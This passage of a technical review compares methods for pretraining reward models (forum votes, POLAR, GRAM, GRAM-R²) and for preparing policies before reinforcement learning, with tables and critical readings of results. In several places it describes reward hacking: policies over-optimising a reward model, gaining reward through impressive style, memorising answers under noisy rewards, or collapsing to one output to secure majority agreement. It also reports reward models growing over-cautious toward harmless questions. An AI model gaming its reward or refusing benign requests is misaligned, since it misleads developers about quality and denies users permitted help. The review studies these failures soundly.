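| Questions with checkable answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

RMB consists mainly of GPT-4's judgements, which people then checked. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix conversation, code, mathematics and safety. Of the forums, Stack Exchange produced the best reward model on every test, and that model came close to or beat one built from conventional preference data. The model trained on Reddit did little better than chance at predicting which response Arena users preferred.

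Training on the mathematics pairs worked about as well as training on pairs from all of Stack Exchange, even for ordinary conversation. Pairs from its programming site gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. Another explanation is that these sites share rules and moderation, so their voters reward direct and complete answers whatever the subject. The low scores for Quora and Reddit fit this explanation, since those forums cover at least as many subjects but have different norms.

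Filtering improved the Quora data far more than the Stack Exchange data. When Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs that an existing reward model ranked the same way as the voters, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. Some of Quora's improvement presumably comes from copying that reward model's rankings.

For the main experiment, they used only Stack Exchange and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs. They say they follow Askell and colleagues' binary approach, but the procedure they describe applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to pairs ranked by votes, and they don't mention good and bad labels or a language-modelling loss. Since they didn't test those additions, it is unclear whether a large modern model still needs them.

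They used about 10,000 pairs per step because larger batches had given better results in a trial with a fixed number of steps. But with the number of steps fixed, larger batches also meant more data, so the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than from batch size itself.

What the models gained from more votes depended on the kind of test:

- Some tests pair a sound answer with one that reads well but is off the subject, incomplete or factually wrong. The loss on these fell steadily with more votes at all three sizes.
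- Six tests use questions with checkable answers. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a coding test and on following instructions, but got worse on another coding test and on graduate-level science. The largest model improved on all six.
- Three tests use judgements of overall quality, by Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4. The loss on these soon stopped falling or began to rise, whatever the size of the model.

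Millions of extra votes helped the largest model recognise correct answers, but they didn't bring it closer to what annotators preferred overall. This lack of progress matters most when labels are scarce, because trusted labels are often judgements of overall quality.

In safety tests, the models handled harmful requests better as they trained on more votes, until the improvement levelled off. Later in training, they became too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

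After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped while its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. This happened in a single run, and they don't report a test that would distinguish their explanation from ordinary training instability.

### Length and style

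Longer answers tend to win more votes on Stack Exchange, partly because their authors put more work into them. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' choices followed answer length on held-out pairs. At first the models favoured long answers much more than the voters did. This gap shrank with more training and was smaller in larger models.

The improvement came almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer won. Very early in training, a model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then hardly changed, while accuracy on the second rose slowly for the rest of the run. A model trained on few pairs can lower its loss quickly by learning that long answers usually win, but it needs many more pairs to learn the exceptions.

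More data can therefore correct a model's exaggeration of the voters' bias, but it does not train the model to be less biased than the voters. Even at the end of training, the models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the votes did.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style also explained the flat results on overall quality. If annotators like long, heavily formatted answers and the reward model comes to care less about these features, its agreement with the annotators may fall even as it judges content better. They tested this by predicting the annotators' choices from a combined score:

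combined score = α × (difference in reward) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in lists) + β₃ × (difference in headers) + β₄ × (difference in bold text)

The weights for each test set are the ones that best fit its recorded choices. Because they are fitted and tested on the same pairs, adding style can't raise the loss, so the size of the drop is more informative than the fact that it occurs. The drop was large for Arena users and GPT-4 but very small for HelpSteer2's annotators, who had followed written guidelines. For Arena users and GPT-4, it also grew with training, as one would expect if the reward model was relying less on style.

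With the adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more votes still didn't improve the results. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the annotators disagree about more than style.

Length can also distort tests of correctness. In one set of programming questions, Claude 3 Haiku's answers were mostly right when short and wrong when long. A reward model could score well on those pairs just by preferring the shorter answer, so Wang and colleagues removed them.

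### Fine-tuning on small and large sets

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models with and without the first stage on three datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). The table shows how pretraining on votes changed accuracy, averaged over 18 tests after adjusting for style, and how many tests had higher or lower accuracy.

| Fine-tuning set | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
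|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | +2.6 points (15 better, 3 worse) | +3.3 points (17 better, 1 worse) |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | +1.2 points (13 better, 4 worse) | +1.4 points (12 better, 5 worse) |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | +1.3 points (17 better, 1 worse) | +0.3 points (11 better, 7 worse) |

Pretraining helped most with the smallest set, as it had for Askell and colleagues. With 800,000 pairs, the larger model gained almost nothing on average.

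The biggest improvements were in reasoning, code and resistance to misleading answers. With HelpSteer2, the smaller model rose 8.4 percentage points on RewardBench's reasoning questions, from 88.0% to 96.4%, which Wang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 9.57%. The larger model rose from 60.8% to 69.3% on RM-Bench's code questions and from 69.9% to 77.2% on a set of mathematics problems. These gains are less useful than they look, because a program can often check code and mathematics directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such checks have replaced reward models for much of this work.

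Gains on overall quality were smaller. With HelpSteer2, agreement with Arena users rose by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. This was still better than adding votes alone, which had brought no steady improvement on the same judgements before fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to give the model knowledge about answers that it can use once it learns from a few thousand trusted labels which qualities count.

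Some scores fell. With HelpSteer2, the smaller model lost 1.5 points on following instructions, and with UltraFeedback it lost 2.3 points on RewardBench's safety questions. With RLHFlow, the larger model lost 1.6 points on RM-Bench's mathematics. Many of the other losses are too small to mean much. RewardBench's chat section has 358 questions, for example, so a fall from 97.49% to 97.21% is a difference of one question. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it's hard to tell which of the small gains and losses are real.

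Adjusting for style makes pretraining's effect look smaller than it would be in use. On OffsetBias, a set of well-written but wrong answers, the smaller model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 gained 7.7 points from pretraining with the adjustment and 18.6 without it. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the reward model's raw score, so the unadjusted result better indicates how easily a policy could raise its reward by writing in an impressive style.

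One version of the smaller model was fine-tuned on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs after pretraining, and another on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without it. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of how many labels the votes replaced, because the pairs come from different datasets. The pretrained version did better on 13 of the 18 tests. It also picked better responses on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, scoring 70.3 against 67.9. It did worse on RMB's helpfulness questions, at 77.0% against 78.4%.

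HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback differ in more than size, so we can't conclude that pretraining saved 93,000 labels. Trained people rated HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback, and the prompts and responses differ too. Even without pretraining, the model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 beat the one fine-tuned on UltraFeedback on 7 of the 18 tests, with about a fourteenth as many pairs. Measuring how many labels pretraining saves would require fine-tuning on different amounts of the same data, with and without pretraining.

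A developer may not need all 15 million votes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the largest model that had been pretrained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and 5 million pairs gave a large part of the benefit. With more pairs, accuracy on checkable questions improved fairly steadily. The other measures fluctuated but generally improved too.

### Choosing the best of many responses

The tests above use pairs that someone else selected. Best-of-N sampling is closer to real use because the reward model picks from a policy's own responses, and a single serious mistake can decide the result. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have a fault that leads the reward model to score them as excellent. They would hardly affect its accuracy on random pairs. But with 64 responses to each prompt, at least one has the fault 47% of the time, and with 256 responses the figure is 92%.

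Best-of-N is also a limited test, because it can select only from what the policy already writes. It moves the policy's output away from the original by a KL divergence of at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 3.2 for 64 responses and 4.5 for 256. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and can push a policy towards responses it would almost never have written.

Wang and colleagues first used best-of-N with models pretrained on votes but not yet fine-tuned. As these models trained on more votes, they chose shorter answers from 256 responses by a 7-billion-parameter assistant. On Arena Hard, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, another set of prompts with an AI judge, its choices were best after only 600,000 pairs.

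The instructions to the two judges probably explain much of this difference. The Arena Hard judge must write its own answer first, then look for responses that are helpful, relevant and concise. The Alpaca Eval judge only has to choose the better response from a human point of view, and it tends to favour longer ones. The best amount of pretraining therefore depends on the standard the model has to meet. Developers should save several versions during training and compare them on trusted labels.

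After fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 64 responses per prompt. For the smaller reward model, pretraining on votes raised the Arena Hard score from 65.9 to 70.3 with HelpSteer2, from 67.9 to 72.1 with UltraFeedback and from 72.4 to 74.6 with RLHFlow. The larger reward model chose from a stronger assistant's responses and gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points, starting from scores near 90. Results on Alpaca Eval were less consistent. With HelpSteer2, the score rose by 2.6 points for the smaller reward model and 3.1 for the larger, but with RLHFlow the smaller model's score fell by 2.3.

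### Reinforcement learning and outside checks

Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train two policies from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, each with a different 72-billion-parameter reward model. They fine-tuned both reward models on the company's own preference data, but had pretrained only one of them on votes.

| Test | Without pretraining on votes | With pretraining on votes |
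|---|---|---|
| In-house mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| In-house code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| In-house open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| In-house creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| In-house instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Every score rose, so the benefit can persist after reinforcement learning. In the paper's summary, the in-house gains are 4 to 8%. That range matches the percentage-point gains in code, writing and instruction following, but mathematics gained only 2.3 points and open questions 1.1. On the public tests, the gains were about two points on Arena Hard and close to zero on the other two.

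Outsiders can't reproduce this comparison because the preference data and five of the eight tests are private. Wang and colleagues also don't give the number of preference pairs, so the result can't show how many labels the votes saved. The in-house tests follow the Arena Hard method, which relies on an AI judge. The comparison also includes only one policy for each reward model, and two runs with the same reward model might differ by a point or two.

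Other parts can be tested. Wang and colleagues released the pretrained 72-billion-parameter model and versions fine-tuned on the three public datasets. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses the UltraFeedback version as one of the baselines for its own reward models. The Hugging Face page for Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't link to a dataset from them, but other researchers could collect similar pairs from the public archives of Stack Exchange. They could then fine-tune on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pairs from one trusted source to measure how many fewer labels are needed after pretraining, which has not yet been measured.

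More preference pairs don't guarantee a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. The paper used the pooled data as the main training set rather than as a first stage before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from forum votes.

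*WildReward* (2026) used a similar signal, training reward models on users' reactions in chat logs, without preference pairs from annotators. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, matched or beat several conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one throughout.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a large reward model trained on human-written stories and the preferences implied by their Reddit votes. The paper's other experiments use a frozen copy of this model as their reference standard. The model can supply unlimited consistent labels, but they follow the ranking implied by Reddit votes, which the paper notes doesn't represent explicit comparisons by human raters. A method that does well in these experiments has learned to satisfy a model of Reddit voters, including any biases the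 model learned from them.

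## Pretraining a reward model without preference labels

Forum votes don't cover text that people rarely post on forums, such as discharge summaries or contract clauses, but a developer can collect prompts in those fields and have models write any number of responses. Several recent methods pretrain a reward model on such text without votes or human judgements. They train the reward model to recognise which language model wrote a text, train it to write responses, or train it on labels it has produced. All of these methods also use ordinary preference labels at some point, often in large numbers.

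### POLAR: recognising which model wrote a text

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, by Shihan Dou and colleagues, introduced POLAR (policy discriminative learning). Like DPO, it relies on the fact that any set of scores, combined with a drift penalty, defines a target policy. POLAR uses this relation in reverse, getting the scores from a model that measures how closely a response matches the target policy's behaviour. Any policy can serve as the target, so pretraining needs no standard of quality.

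Dou and colleagues built the training data as follows:

1. Take the opening of a random piece of ordinary text, up to 1,024 tokens long, as the prompt.
2. Pick two models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model.
3. Have one model write two continuations and the other write one.
4. Use one of the first model's continuations as the reference. Count its other continuation as the better candidate and the other model's as the worse.

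This produced 3.6 trillion tokens. Chat models answering instructions wrote only about 1% of them, so the reward model learned almost entirely from continuations of ordinary text. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but each score now depends on the reference as well as the candidate:

loss = −ln sigmoid(score(reference, same model's text) − score(reference, other model's text))

For a given prompt and reference, this loss is lowest when, apart from a constant,

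score = ln [P(candidate if the reference's author wrote it) / P(candidate if another model wrote it)]

This formula doesn't measure quality. If the reference comes from a weak model that repeats itself, a repetitive candidate should score higher than a good one. Dou and colleagues even kept some of this repetition in the data, shortening repeated passages without removing them completely.

Pretraining alone gives a poor judge of quality. After pretraining, the 1.8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 66.3% of the time on a test of human preferences, compared with 65.5% for a much simpler method that used an OpenAI model to measure how similar in meaning each candidate was to the reference. Among smaller models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the pretraining loss by about 9%, but this shows only that larger models are better at telling authors apart.

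POLAR learns what counts as a good response during fine-tuning. Company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. POLAR does not show that the method works with little labeled data, since its fine-tuning set has about 14 times as many examples as HelpSteer2 has pairs.

Dou and colleagues misleadingly contrast POLAR's 150,000 labels with the tens of millions behind other reward models. The 15 million they count for *WorldPM* are almost all forum votes. For Skywork's reward model, they give 40 million labelled examples in one place and 80,000 pairs in another. If the smaller figure is right, Skywork used about half as many labels as POLAR.

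The fine-tuning data also has no examples in which a candidate beats its reference, because the reference is always the best of the three responses. Training a policy with POLAR therefore does little to encourage answers better than the references.

### How much of POLAR's benefit comes from pretraining

To test accuracy, Dou and colleagues gave POLAR the top-ranked response to each prompt as a reference and had it choose the better of the second and third. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model. The difference was much larger on science and technical questions, at 81.0% against 54.8%. But POLAR had an advantage because it was given a good answer for comparison. Adding that answer to the prompt mostly made the other reward models worse, which isn't surprising because nobody had trained them to use it.

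Dou and colleagues also used the same human rankings to train a reward model without the pretraining and another with neither the pretraining nor the reference. They used each reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct with PPO. The policy scores below are averages over 20 benchmarks, and the policy scored 56.49 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 1.8B | Policy score, 7B |
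|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, no reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Fine-tuning only, with reference | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, with reference | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The reference explains most of the gain in accuracy. For the larger reward model, pretraining on 3.6 trillion tokens made no real difference to accuracy on pairs, but it raised the policy's score by 2.4 points. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that a policy in training produces many responses unlike those in the test pairs, and the pretrained reward model scores these better.

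The reinforcement learning used 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. These answers contain a lot of information about how to respond well, so Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the four policies directly on them.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuned on the references | PPO with *WorldPM* | PPO with POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
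| InternLM3, 8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 60.49 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.36 | not tested | 49.64 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 58.83 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 67.15 | 70.47 |

Copying the references helped little or not at all, so the benefit comes from using them to score the policy's own attempts. POLAR also beat the 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM* model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The two reward models also differ in their fine-tuning labels and use of references, so this result doesn't show that recognising authors is a better first stage than predicting votes.

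Most of the improvement came on open-ended questions. InternLM3 rose from 40.8 to 63.3 on Arena Hard, but its average in mathematics rose only from 83.1 to 85.2. The overall averages combine percentages with scores from two tests marked out of ten, so those two tests hardly affect the result.

Two examples in the paper show how much POLAR's score can depend on resemblance to the reference answer. In the first, the question is how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is one sentence giving the correct number, three. A reworded version of that sentence scores −1.3, a response that spells out the word and then correctly answers three scores −6.5, and the reference sentence with the wrong number scores −9.5. The correct response that shows its steps therefore scores 5.1 points below the reworded sentence and only 3.0 points above the wrong answer. In the second example, which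 asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, a good summary in different words scores only 0.8 points higher than a near-copy of the reference that adds dark wizards to the plot.

### GRAM: learning to write both responses

GRAM is a *generative* reward model. It keeps the language model's usual output layer, reads a prompt and two responses, and predicts the letter "A" or "B" for the better one. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, found that this design did better than the usual scalar score on unfamiliar kinds of data, though worse on data like its training set. Language models often favour whichever response comes first or second, so GRAM compares each pair in both orders:

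score = [P("A" with the candidate first) + P("B" with the candidate second)] / 2

In the first training stage, the model learns to write two responses to the same prompt, one after the other:

loss = −ln P(response 1 given the prompt) − ln P(response 2 given the prompt and response 1)

The data don't indicate which response is better. The second term should teach the model how answers to the same question differ, which is useful when it later compares them. When Wang, Gan and colleagues removed this term, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 1.9 percentage points.

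The second stage trains the model to predict the preferred letter, using labelled pairs. Its target is a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, a technique called label smoothing. If d is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its raw score for the wrong one, the loss becomes

loss = −ln sigmoid(d) + 0.1 × d

As with targets based on vote counts, the loss is lowest at a finite difference, here ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

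The main experiment used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. Only the second stage used their labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the first stage raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.8% to 82.1%, and label smoothing raised it to 83.6%. The starting models were versions of Llama that had already been through RLHF, so they had learned something about human preferences before either stage.

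Wang, Gan and colleagues tested how many labels a new task needs by using up to 10,000 labelled pairs to adapt GRAM to judging summaries. In a smaller experiment, they skipped the 400,000 general labels and trained the model on unlabelled text, then on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | General labelled pairs | Labelled summary pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
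|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5,000 | 56.5% |
| 100,000, no summaries | None | 5,000 | 67.4% |
| 100,000 on mixed tasks | None | 5,000 | 71.6% |
| 100,000, summaries only | None | 5,000 | 74.7% |
| 400,000 on mixed tasks | 400,000 | 3,000 | 75.6% |
| None | None | 92,000 | 77.8% |

The model trained on 3,000 labels had already learned from 400,000 others, so comparing it with the model trained on 92,000 doesn't show a thirtyfold reduction in the labels needed. Some of those 400,000 probably concerned summaries too, since the collection contains preference data on them. The model trained on 3,000 was also 2.2 points less accurate than the one trained on 92,000.

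The four rows with 5,000 labels are better evidence. Even unlabelled text from other fields raised accuracy by 11 points, and unlabelled summaries raised it by 18. This suggests that developers should generate unlabelled responses to the prompts they care about. The size of the gain is less certain, because the model without the first stage did little better than guessing. Better training settings for that model might have narrowed the gap.

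GRAM also needs a second response for comparison, but that response doesn't have to be good. During reinforcement learning, Wang, Gan and colleagues used the policy's own answer, produced by choosing the most likely next token at every step. The reward then measures how often a sampled response beats that answer.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a fixed rival. The policy won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO, 8.8% after PPO with the best reward model trained without the first stage, and 12.6% after PPO with GRAM. During training, they also scored the policy's answers with another reward model, trained on separate preference data, as a stand-in for true quality. By this measure, over-optimisation began early with the other reward models but didn't appear with GRAM. Because these runs used the reward models trained on the large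 general set, they don't show whether GRAM would work as well after learning from only 5,000 labels.

### GRAM-R²: learning from its own labels

In *self-training*, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used self-training to build a reward model that writes a reason before choosing a response.

They began with a separate model whose only job is to write reasons. It learned from 40,500 examples in HelpSteer3, where people had compared two responses and explained their judgement. Given a pair and a label, it writes an argument for that label. Wang, Mu and colleagues used it to add reasons to a million labelled pairs from public datasets and trained the first version of the reward model on the result. They then ran three rounds of self-training:

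1. The reward model labels 750,000 new pairs drawn from Stack Exchange, without using the site's votes.
2. A filter keeps the 500,000 best examples.
3. The separate model writes reasons for the labels.
4. The reward model trains again on these examples and all the earlier ones.

After three rounds, the training set contained 2.5 million examples, and the reward model had labeled 60% of them. Wang, Mu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on HelpSteer3.

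This loop can amplify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose its first version slightly favours longer answers. It then labels many longer answers as better, including some that are worse. The separate model writes an argument for whatever label it receives, so it may describe a padded answer as thorough. The reward model trains on these arguments, becomes more biased towards length, and labels the next batch with even more confidence.

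To filter the labels, the reward model judges each pair several times and keeps the majority verdict. It discards low-confidence verdicts, and simple rules remove reasons that are too long, lack a verdict or have the wrong format. Wang, Mu and colleagues got the best results by keeping 500,000 examples per round. Keeping 300,000 lost useful information, while keeping 700,000 let in too many doubtful labels.

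Like extra votes, repeated verdicts correct random errors but not systematic ones. If a bias makes the model choose the wrong response on a certain pair 70% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will be wrong 84% of the time. The confidence check can make this worse, because a model that favours length will be most confident when one answer is much longer. The million labelled pairs help limit the bias because they stay in the training set every round. A developer with only a few thousand trusted labels would have less protection and should check each new version on held-out trusted pairs, with the results broken down by length.

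When there are several possible reasons for a label, the method chooses between four of them with the score

−ln P(reason given the pair and label) / ln P(reason alone)

A reason with a log-probability of −40 in context and −100 on its own scores −0.4. A vague reason with log-probabilities of −40 and −50 scores −0.8, so the more specific reason scores higher. This discourages stock phrases but doesn't ensure that the reason is correct.

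The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same million labelled pairs without reasons. Self-training on labels without reasons reached only 80.4%, so most of the gain depended on the reasons, which the separate model had learned to write from human explanations. A version trained without the million labelled pairs still scored 82.6%. That is encouraging for developers with few labels, but this version needed 40,500 examples with written explanations, which cost much more than simple choices.

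Wang, Mu and colleagues also adapted the model to science and technical questions with 1,000 labelled pairs. It scored 17.1 percentage points higher than a language model trained on those pairs alone. But the pairs came from HelpSteer3, which had already supplied the examples for the separate model and for the final fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what 1,000 labels could achieve in a field that the earlier stages hadn't covered.

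### Choosing between these methods and votes

| First stage | Data it needs | Preference labels in the main experiments | Reference when scoring | Evidence with a few thousand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes (*WorldPM*) | 15 million pairs | 7,000 to 800,000 pairs | None | 2.6 to 3.3 points better on average over 18 tests, with 7,000 pairs |
| POLAR | 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 models | 150,000 rankings | A good answer to each prompt | None in its paper |
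| GRAM | 100,000 to 400,000 pairs of responses | 400,000 pairs | Any other response | 11 to 18 points better on summaries, with 5,000 pairs |
| GRAM-R² | 1.5 million unlabelled pairs | 1 million pairs, plus 40,500 with reasons | Any other response | 17 points better with 1,000 pairs, from a dataset used earlier in training |

GRAM's first stage is the easiest to try for a developer with a few thousand labels. It needs only prompts from the target field and a model to answer them, and Wang, Gan and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight GPUs. Pretraining on forum votes has been tested on many more tasks and on much larger models, so it is the safer choice when forum discussions resemble the target task. The gains in the table are a poor basis for choosing between the two methods, because the 18-point improvement comes from a single task with a weak baseline.

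POLAR is practical mainly for developers who can start from an already pretrained model. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the text. Fine-tuning it took about eight GPU-hours. POLAR also needs a good reference answer to every prompt used in reinforcement learning. These answers are easy to get if a stronger model can write them and the goal is to approach that model's quality. If experts have to write them, the work could take as much time as the method was meant to save. Dou and colleagues report early signs that an answer to a different prompt can serve as the reference if it calls for similar reasoning, but they haven't tested this systematically.

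A count of training labels can also leave out labels used for design choices. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, trains a reward model for images and text without human labels but uses a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to read. GRAM's smoothing level and the number of examples GRAM-R² keeps per round come from tests on benchmarks that also appear in the main results. A developer should count these labels in the budget and keep a separate labelled set for the final test.

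That test should include a model fine-tuned on the same trusted labels without any first stage. If the budget allows, it should also include a short reinforcement learning run with each reward model, because POLAR's pretraining improved the policy without making its larger reward model more accurate on pairs.

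## Preparing the policy before reinforcement learning

Even an accurate reward model can only score the responses that the policy generates. If the policy never generates a good answer to a prompt, reinforcement learning has no good answer to reinforce.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and a program rewards each response with 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO compares the responses within a group, so a group whose rewards are all equal gives no signal. With success rate p and G independent samples,

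P(no success) = (1 − p)^G

P(all rewards equal) = (1 − p)^G + p^G

If the policy succeeds on 1% of samples, about 92% of groups of eight (0.99^8) contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. It would take 69 samples per prompt for an even chance of at least one success. Raising the success rate before reinforcement learning is usually more efficient. At a 10% success rate, only 43% of groups of eight would contain no success, so the share of useful groups would rise from 8% to 57%.

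Practice on easier problems can raise the policy's success rate on harder ones, but the policy must already solve some problems to begin learning. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes specialised image tasks on which the starting model almost never gives a valid response, so learning stalls completely. Prompts that the policy nearly always solves are just as uninformative. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that, for large groups, the average size of the advantage is greatest at a success rate of 50%. It is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so at 1% it is about a fifth of its maximum.

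In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 250 problems, with eight samples for each. When they picked problems at random, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were wasted because their rewards were equal. They then had a smaller model attempt every problem 16 times and used its results to favour problems that the policy would probably solve only some of the time. This cut the share to 14%, but final accuracy hardly changed (56.1% against 54.5%, averaged over three runs). *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the policy the opening of a reference solution, which makes many otherwise hopeless problems learnable. This requires written solutions, which are rare in fields where experts have to judge the answers.

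A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so even a group of eight failed responses produces nonzero advantages. This helps if the scores reflect real differences, such as one failed proof getting further than another. But if the scores are mostly error, a policy that never succeeds may learn from noise, which is worse than learning nothing.

### Weak supervision works for some policies and not others

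In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting policy matters when supervision is poor. They used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. These tasks have checkable answers, and none of the rewards come from human or AI preferences, so the results apply only indirectly to training with a reward model.

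Rahman and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. This removes the problems the model is least likely to solve, but if its true success rate on a problem is 1 in 16, all eight attempts in a group still fail 60% of the time. Checking the attempts also requires correct answers, so their experiments with eight training problems relied on answers to a much larger pool.

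When trained on only eight problems, the models differed mainly in how long they kept improving. Rahman and colleagues recorded the first step at which the average training reward reached 99% of its highest value. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in the subject took 302 steps to reach that point and gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. In science, the same two models took 268 and 61 steps and gained 14.5 and 1.8 points on a set of hard questions. Training beyond that point added little. The Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially.

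This comparison isn't entirely fair to Llama. Only the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, so part of Qwen's gain may come from learning to present answers in the required format.

Rahman and colleagues tested noisy rewards by replacing some of the correct answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. For most models, training still worked well when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama's results in those subjects and Qwen's on graph puzzles got worse when 50% or more were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. These errors follow no simple rule across problems, so the result is weak evidence about reward models with a systematic bias, such as one towards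 length.

The last setting used no correct answers. One reward measured the model's confidence in its own response, and every model trained on it eventually collapsed. The other, which rewarded a response for agreeing with the majority of the model's samples, helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved in science for a while, then got worse as it converged on a single output, which guarantees agreement even when the answer is wrong.

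Rahman and colleagues call a response *faithful* if its written reasoning is consistent with the final answer and contains what is needed to justify it. In all three subjects, the best predictor of which models failed was the variety among their faithful responses. In mathematics, Llama's responses were more varied overall than Qwen's but less faithful. An AI judge found that many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them. Faithfulness alone didn't separate the models in the other two subjects. Nearly all of them scored high in science, and Llama scored about the same as Qwen on graph puzzles.

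### Five starting points for one Llama model

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether preparation could rescue the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in mathematics. They took the base model and a copy they had further pretrained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned each on the same 43,500 problems in two ways, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. This produced four starting points, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version was the fifth. They then trained all five with reinforcement learning in each weak setting.

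| Starting point | 8 problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned version | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Base model + final solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Base model + reasoning traces | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| More pretraining + final solutions | Little or no gain | Modest gain | Little or no gain |
| More pretraining + reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

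A likely reason is that continued pretraining makes correct mathematical steps more probable, while the traces teach the model to write those steps before it answers. Rewarding the right answer then also strengthens the reasoning that led to it, which can help on new problems. A model that goes straight to the solution has fewer such steps to strengthen, so it can raise its reward mainly by memorising answers. The AI judge also rated the reasoning of the model with both kinds of preparation as the most faithful, which fits this explanation.

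The traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the final solutions. Rahman and colleagues consider this difference negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of pretraining, but some of the benefit may come from the extra tokens rather than the reasoning. The experiment also covers only one model and one subject.

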